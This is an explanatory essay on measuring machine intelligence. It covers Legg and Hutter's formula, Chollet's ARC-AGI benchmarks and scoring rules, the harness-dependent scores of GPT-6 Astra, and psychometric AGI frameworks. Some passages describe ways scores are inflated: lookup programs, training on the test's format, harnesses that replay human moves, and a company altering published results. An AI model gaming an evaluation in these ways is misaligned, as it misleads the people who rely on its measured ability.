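The weights in the formula depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose the toy case used a different machine with a built-in instruction for chess, so that chess took 3 bits and the paying button took 10. The specialist would then score 0.125 and the generalist about 0.022, which reverses their order.

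Legg and Hutter's partial answer was that any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing machines alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple. But the effect can still be large, because ten bits change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how bad this could get. One of their proofs works as follows:

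1. Take AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the original machine, and note the first action it chooses.
2. Define an environment that pays nothing for ever after that action and the maximum for ever after any other.
3. Choose a new machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and shares the remaining 0.1% among all environments as before.
4. On the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

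Step 3 makes the other environments' descriptions only about ten bits longer, so the translation between the machines can be quite short. By a similar argument, there is a machine on which an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Even if nobody would choose such a machine, excluding it on principle requires a definition of what makes a machine natural, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to define this have failed. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents practise on sample environments before the test, so that a good learner can adapt to the machine. This would help with most machines, but the agent would need a fresh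 start after each practice run, because a mistake in the environment in step 2 can never be undone.

The proof is less damaging to a practical test than it sounds, because testers can publish the machine in advance, try several others and report whether the ranking changes. AIQ's results held up under small changes to one machine, but Legg and Veness admit that it was the only basic design they tried. The proof does show that the formula doesn't remove human judgement from the test. Someone has to choose the machine that sets the weights, so Goertzel's complaint about the weights in compound tests applies here too.

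### Simple environments and free resources

Even on a sensible machine, the simplest environments can dominate the score. The generalist in the toy case got 87% of its score from the game where one button gives a reward. In AIQ, almost 40% of the programs were ten symbols long or less. Legg and Veness reply that programs of 20 symbols or more still had significant weight, and their sampling method concentrated on programs of 20 to 40 symbols because those were more informative.

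Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments they produced seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. Complex environments may therefore count for a fair amount in total without resembling anything people care about. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, and a realistic job would probably take far more bits. If two systems differed only in how well they did that job, AIQ would almost certainly never detect the difference. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would make realistic problems more likely. Its designers would then have to decide which features of the world to include, much as the designers of the coffee test did.

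The formula also leaves out how much computation an agent uses. MC-AIXI needed far more than the other agents, but this did not lower its AIQ. Legg and Hutter defend the omission by imagining a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They apply the same reasoning to an impossibly large table of stored answers, which would count as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Their position is fair if the aim is only to find out what a machine can do, but computation also matters to someone choosing between research methods. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency is worth measuring separately.

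The formula rewards fast learning during the test, since an agent earns less while it is still working out what to do, but it doesn't adjust for what the agent knew beforehand. Leike and Hutter show that an ordinary program could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's responses for enough of the early turns, because later rewards count for very little in their version of the measure. Such a program would learn nothing during the test, and its score would reflect the work of whoever supplied the responses. Chollet's 2019 definition addresses this by taking a system's prior knowledge and experience into account.

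## What does ARC-AGI measure, and what have its scores shown?

A program that stores answers in advance can score as well on a test as one that works them out. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, addressed this problem in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can give a system skill at almost any fixed task, either by building in their own knowledge or by supplying enough training data. A high score may then reflect their effort and budget more than the system's ability to learn. Chollet proposed measuring that ability directly, by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

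Chollet published a set of puzzles with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, a foundation he set up with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions and runs an annual competition. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the newest version, according to one of the two scores ARC Prize published for the model.

### Chollet's definition

In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places. His formal definition has several terms. Without the ones that weight tasks by importance and average over different courses of training, it comes to

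intelligence = average over tasks of D / (P + E)

- **D** is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution the system has to work out beyond what its training shows.
- **P** stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system had before it started on the task.
- **E** is experience, the relevant new information it received while learning.

Suppose two systems learn the same task equally well, so that D is 0.6 for both and an ordinary exam would give them the same mark. The first had little built-in knowledge and little practice, with P = 0.1 and E = 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second had more of both, with P = 0.7 and E = 0.8, so it scores 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4.

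Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, a problem Legg and Hutter's formula shares. To get around this, he designed his puzzles to keep P and E small and roughly equal for everyone. Each puzzle has its own rule, gives only a few examples and assumes only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry, which children acquire before about age four. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a test in English would disadvantage people who don't speak English and any AI that hadn't read a lot of it.

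This only works if developers cooperate or can't cheat. If a company trains its model on a million similar puzzles, it raises P in a way the test can't detect.

### A grid puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle, simpler than most real ones. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
Example 1        Example 2            Test

0 2 0   0 0 0    3 3 0 0   0 0 0 0    0 4 0 0
0 0 0 → 0 2 0    0 0 0 0 → 0 0 0 0    0 4 4 0 → ?
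5 5 5   5 5 5    0 0 0 0   3 3 0 0    0 0 0 0
                 5 5 5 5   5 5 5 5    0 0 0 0
                                      5 5 5 5
```

In the first example, a coloured cell drops one row and rests on the bar of 5s. In the second, the cells drop two rows, so the rule can't be that everything moves down one row. The intended rule is that the shape falls until it lands, so the answer has a 4 in the second column of the third row and two 4s below it, resting on the bar.

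A rule that puts every coloured cell in the row just above the bar also fits both examples, but on the test grid it would flatten the shape. Most people would never consider this rule, because they see the three 4s as one object and expect a falling object to keep its shape. A solver without that core knowledge would have no reason to prefer the intended answer.

Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and usually include three examples. The solver must construct the whole output grid and gets two attempts.

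### ARC-AGI-1 and the first reasoning models

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people tried the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. This showed that the puzzles were solvable, but two people are far too few to show how a typical adult would score.

AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI for years. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models much larger hardly raised scores, and even GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in 2025, reached only about 10%. In the 2024 competition, an entry scored 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before answering.

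In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize first estimated the cost at about $20 a puzzle and later raised the estimate roughly tenfold. With 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%. The model wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, so it could work through a new problem instead of relying only on patterns from training.

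Chollet predicted that making language models bigger would not be enough, and these results support him. The base models of early 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they couldn't reason before answering. But o3 came from adding reasoning to a language model, so the results don't support the view that language models were a dead end.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grid format but required solvers to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved.

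That doesn't mean most people could solve them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses cases in which only two to five of nine people found the intended solution, and the question of why the human baseline is so low. Ambiguous puzzles and hard puzzles would both produce this pattern.

Scores rose from almost zero to about 90% in 16 months. The late 2025 figures below come from Chollet and colleagues, the same essay on the human baseline, and the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The last figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

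| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0% | – |
| o3 | 2025 | 1–2% | – |
| NVARC, competition winner | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | – |

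The company Poetiq's harness repeatedly generated, checked and revised solutions, which added 23 points to the score and multiplied the cost per puzzle by 38. GPT-5.2 nearly matched that score at about a sixteenth of the cost. By then, machines were already cheaper per puzzle than the human testers, whom ARC Prize had paid $5 per puzzle plus at least $115 for attending.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

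ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win, and has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize used automated play to check that random moves would almost never win a level, apart from the easy opening ones.

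Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because a system that understands a game should need fewer of them than one that tries everything. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level that the AI completes:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

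Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first try, or the higher of the two middle values if there is an even number of people. If four people finished a level in 18, 22, 25 and 31 actions, the baseline would be 25. An AI that took 40 actions would score (25/40)², or 39%, and one that took 12 would get the maximum of 115%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, here 125 actions, where the score would be 4%. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count as actions.

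Later levels carry more weight in the score for the whole game. If an AI matched the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, scored 39% on the fifth and failed the sixth, its score would be

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.39) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ≈ 57%

The final score is the average of all the game scores. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels completed, so speed on early levels can't make up for failing the last one.

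ARC Prize changed this rule shortly after launch. At first the baseline was the second-best player and the maximum was 100%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the rule changed because one player's lucky choice could set a baseline that was very hard to match, and because a player who beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100%. The new rule raised the scores of both people and machines by about half a percentage point. It was still the latest scoring change in ARC Prize's log in late November 2026, so it wasn't a response to Astra.

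### What "100% solvable" means

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games. It paid members of the public to play unfamiliar games for 90 minutes at a centre in San Francisco, and about ten people tried each one. A game qualified if at least two people finished it. On the 25 public games, the published results add up to 145 solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished another. OpenAI, which had an interest in a low figure, estimated that the average tester scored 48% under the official scoring rule.

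The blogger momom2 accuses ARC Prize of choosing a metric that guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. This is partly fair. The baseline comes only from people who finished the level, so "the median human" in ARC Prize's results is better than the median participant. Squaring also makes moderate inefficiency look severe.

But the squaring in the metric can't explain the low scores at launch, when every leading model scored below 1%. The best figure in the revised paper is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Any level completed within the action limit earns at least 4%, so that model must have failed roughly seven-eighths or more of the levels, counted by weight.

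Some simple programs had looked better in a 2025 preview competition. The winner, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on hidden games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the preview ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Programs could take as many as 96,000 steps in a game, so the preview rewarded the long searches that the final rule penalises.

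The best score by a language model stayed very low until the summer of 2026. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. He remarked, half-jokingly, that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. Later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and Astra followed in September.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

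ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's own programming interface. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history grows too long it compacts it so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The costs here are rounded to the nearest $100:

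| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More thinking made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves and so made fewer calls to the model. Astra matched people in the number of actions it needed, but the best Provider Adapter run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or less than $20 a game.

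ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. If that means 96% of all levels, the figure must come from the Provider Adapter runs, because a system that beat the baseline that often would score about 90% or more under the formula.

OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness before Astra came out. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official set-up of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, the paper reports, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

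The case for 99.9% as the fair figure is that people remember their plans between moves, and ARC Prize never asked its human testers to forget them. Customers can also turn on the same features when they use Astra through OpenAI's interface. After OpenAI's July post, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer were fair, but that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as accepting "a potential parity issue", provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

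The case for using the 62.7% score is that if each company brings its own memory system, a difference in scores could come from the model or from the software around it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard set-up. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

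The software alone can make a large difference to a score. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", which suggests that a usable record of the game mattered at least as much as long private reasoning. Strands Agents claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Those two scores may not be comparable, because the lower one came from ARC Prize's semi-private games, which outside developers don't normally have. ARC Prize has shown that a harness can score 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

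Astra's 99.9% score seems the better estimate of what it can do on these games, while 62.7% seems more useful for comparing it with models tested in the same way. Even the lower score is probably above the average person's, which OpenAI estimates at 48% on the easier public games. ARC Prize now accepts results from either harness on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that OpenAI had altered five results after the launch, including the hallucination rate and a rival model's score on a mathematics test, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 figure had changed before the launch, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so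 OpenAI probably switched from the first run to the second and rounded the score differently. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but the published figure is still 62.7%.

### Solvers fitted to the format

Perhaps the most serious criticism of ARC-AGI is that a system can learn the test's format without becoming more intelligent in general. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, provides a good test of this. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. The model can't read or write, and its vocabulary is 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four for things like the end of a row.

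Its designers built in a good deal of knowledge about the puzzles:

1. Each cell came with its row and column, so the model didn't have to discover that the grid had two dimensions.
2. They trained it on ARC puzzles that they had also recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged, which taught it that these changes usually leave the rule intact.
3. For each test puzzle, it generated answers from several transformed versions and reversed the transformations.
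4. Simple checks threw out answers that broke a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of input and output.
5. The model ranked the remaining answers by how likely each one looked across the different versions, and submitted the top two.

The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. This is slightly more than o3's first score in 2024, though o3 was tested on a different set of puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. Eight such models together solved about 80%. On ARC-AGI-2, a single model solved about 17% and the group of eight solved 22%.

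The 76% should be discounted somewhat because the model trained on the examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not on their answers. The puzzles are also public, so its designers could have made choices that happened to suit those puzzles. Still, results from other small solvers support the same conclusion. Chollet and colleagues describe one with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another, with 76,000 parameters, reached 20% on ARC-AGI-1 after training from scratch on each puzzle, with no other data.

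The criticism is right about ARC-AGI-1, because a system that can only solve grid puzzles can score 76% on it, much as Sanghi and Dowe's program got an average IQ score by recognising types of question. Chollet's theory can largely account for this, since it counts knowledge that designers put in as part of P, and these designers put in a lot. But the published percentage isn't adjusted for that knowledge.

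ARC Prize thinks something similar happened with large models. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, until the training covers most kinds of puzzle that could come up. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are ARC's own colour codes. These codes weren't in the instructions, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC data in training. That data may have been included by accident, so this doesn't show that Google trained for the test.

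ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder because ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. It also tried to avoid near-duplicates by checking whether one short program could solve two games. Early trials suggest that these precautions helped against hand-made strategies. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

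Training can still help with the genre. Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a private test of similar puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning says training on the genre would produce this result, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra also came out months after the format became public. Testing Astra on Witness, or on any new set of games by designers outside ARC Prize, would help show whether its ability extends beyond this style of game.

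### ARC Prize and Chollet after saturation

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" in a comment that OpenAI published with the launch. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that the evidence to call it AGI was still lacking. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The 55 short games cover a small part of that definition, since they involve no language, other people or physical world.

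ARC Prize might not have been so careful if the result had gone the other way. When models were scoring below 1%, it released its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If failing the games was evidence that AGI had not been achieved, passing them must be at least some evidence for it. To ARC Prize's credit, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper had already said that the gap between people and machines is a moving target and that new versions would be needed as AI advanced. According to Semafor, Chollet had also told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. By that standard, the rise from under 1% to at least 62.7% in less than six months was real progress.

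Chollet's view of language models has changed. In June 2024, six months before o3, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because its success had drawn so much of the field into language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quoted the remark a month after Astra's release, which could make it look like a response to Astra. By 2025 Chollet was describing the move to systems that adapt while they work on a problem as a turning point, and said that o3 had matched people on his original test.

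He remained doubtful about how far this would go. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. Astra has now adapted to unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them. That weakens the claim about efficient adaptation, at least for games of this kind, but the games cannot test whether a machine can produce such innovation.

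## Can AI be scored on the abilities that psychologists measure in people?

ARC-AGI mostly tests fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists treat this as one ability among many, and also test how much a person knows, how much they can hold in mind and how quickly they work. Two groups of researchers have recently taken the same approach to AI. One adds up the results into a single AGI score, while the other, at Google DeepMind, wants to compare each system with a sample of people and report the abilities separately.

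### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained the pattern. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests.

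Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory grew out of later work of this kind. Researchers gave people many different tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people scored high or low. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the three layers of the theory. The top layer is g. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and auditory processing. The psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 of these. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as finding a route through a maze by eye. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

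CHC theory summarises how people differ, but it doesn't explain why those who score well on one test tend to score well on others. This general factor, g, may reflect a single capacity, mental processes that different tests share, or abilities that help one another develop. Any of these explanations could hold for people but not for a language model.

### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned the theory into a test for machines. The 33 authors include McGrew, as well as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten abilities based on CHC's broad ones and made each worth 10% of the score, so 100% means AGI. They left out touch and movement because they wanted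 to measure a system's mind rather than its sensors and motors.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
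| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a film discussed last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
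| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The framework is a list of tasks rather than a fixed exam, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. Some tasks have a cutoff. To earn both points for common sense, a model must score over 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and over 80% on a set about everyday morality. In science, a top mark on the American Advanced Placement exam in physics, chemistry or biology earns one point, up to a maximum of two. An essay mark of 4 out of 6 on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, earns all three writing points. Other tasks come only with examples, so the grader has to decide whether the system can do them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different scores.

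The cutoffs can make progress look more sudden or slower than it was. A model that improves from 84% to 86% on the everyday physics questions might gain two points, while one that improves from 86% to 99% gains nothing.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Tasks involving images or sound, which the version of GPT-4 tested couldn't handle at all, accounted for 12 of those points. Mathematics added 6 and reasoning 7. Within reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for induction, and none for the task with the hidden sorting rule. Both models produced ideas fluently from stored knowledge, but neither got any of the four points for avoiding made-up facts.

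Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI, because a system that can't keep learning has to be told the same things in every conversation. Developers work around the problem by giving the model a very large amount of text to read each time, such as all the code for a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

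Nobody seems to have published a score for a later model using the same method. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used scores from their 2025 table. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do and is over a year out of date as a measure of the current distance to AGI.

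### Choosing an average

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. This comparison fits badly with their total score, because adding up points lets strong abilities make up for a missing one. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember yesterday's work. They warn about almost exactly this case and recommend reporting the ten abilities along with the total.

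Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to fix the problem by changing the average. The usual arithmetic mean and several stricter averages all belong to one family. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. At p = 0, the formula is defined separately as the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight.

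GPT-5's scores as percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The first two averages are

arithmetic mean = (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57%

geometric mean = (90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0%

One zero makes the whole product zero, however good the other nine scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with one millionth of full marks. His final measure averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. He reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He also gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, but the published scores give a mean of 57% and put his measure at about 23%.

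The table below shows Fourati's measure and the simpler averages for GPT-5. The second column of results uses a floor of 1% instead of one millionth. The third raises memory storage to 30%, his guess at what a future model might do.

| Average | Floor of one millionth | Floor of 1% | Memory storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 15% | 39% | 54% |
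| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Fourati's measure | 23% | 36% | 54% |

The last column supports Fourati's main argument. The arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points when a system gains some ability to remember, even though that removes a serious limitation. But the middle column shows a problem with his solution. His measure rises from 23% to 36% when the memory score changes from one millionth to 1%, a difference no experiment could detect.

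The stricter averages also depend on how finely a tester divides up the abilities. When Fourati recalculates each of the ten scores from its parts, GPT-5's auditory processing score falls from 60% to almost nothing, because GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. A tone-deaf person who hears speech perfectly well would also score very low this way. A blind adult would score zero on the visual tasks and so have a geometric mean of zero for overall intelligence, which is clearly wrong. Whatever formula testers use, they can't work out from the scores alone which missing abilities are crippling.

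Fourati supports his measure by comparing its scores with results on other tests. GPT-5 scores 24% on his measure, close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4 scores 7%, close to its 6% on a difficult set of reasoning problems. These matches are weak evidence, because a percentage on one test doesn't mean the same as a percentage on another. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen to about 90%, but that rise doesn't show whether the models can store memories.

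The type of average matters much more here than the choice of weights. Dropping any one of the ten abilities would leave GPT-5's arithmetic mean between 52% and 63%, but changing the type of average can take the same scores from 57% to zero. Fourati concludes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and suggests publishing the results for the whole range of p. A reader would probably learn more from the ten original scores, which show that the problem is memory.

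### Google DeepMind's two proposals

Google DeepMind's first proposal, the Levels of AGI framework of 2023, is a grid that classifies systems as narrow or general and ranks their performance at five levels. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system is better than everyone. A chess program can be superhuman and still be narrow. The grid gives people a common vocabulary, but testers still have to decide which tasks to use when they rate a general system.

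The cognitive framework of March 2026 is meant to help with that. Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

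The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties to work together. The ten faculties partly overlap with the ten CHC abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't score attention or metacognition separately. They do score speed, which Burnell and colleagues leave out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would still measure speed, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

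Under the protocol, testers first give the system several held-out, independently audited tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty. They then give the same tasks to a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they build a profile of how the system ranks against those people on each faculty.

A profile avoids arbitrary cutoffs, such as 85% on a particular set of questions. It also has no total score, so nobody has to choose between averages. But the researchers still have to combine the task scores within each faculty. They could add them up or use a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty and each person's or system's ability. Some of the problems with averages could therefore recur within each faculty.

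The two groups also disagree about what should count as memory. Suppose a chatbot saves notes on every conversation and searches them when a user asks about last week. Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore the mechanism and measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time, so the chatbot could do well. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see the notes as another contortion. A fair argument for DeepMind's view is that office workers rely on filing systems too. The best argument for the other view is that searching for old facts is different from getting better at a job with experience. A tester could separate the two abilities by checking both whether the chatbot can recall what happened and whether its work improves over a month.

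### What the Kaggle competitions produced

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind admitted in March that good tests didn't exist for much of their list, and that many of the better ones were public. They therefore announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to find new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes came to $200,000, with ten track prizes of $10,000 and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entries closed on 16 April, and the results were due on 1 June.

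*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes benchmarks for metacognition and executive functions that its author entered with one other person. The executive functions benchmark won a track prize. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry on executive functions. Competitions like this can fill in missing parts of the framework, but a full profile requires tests of all ten faculties and human scores on each.

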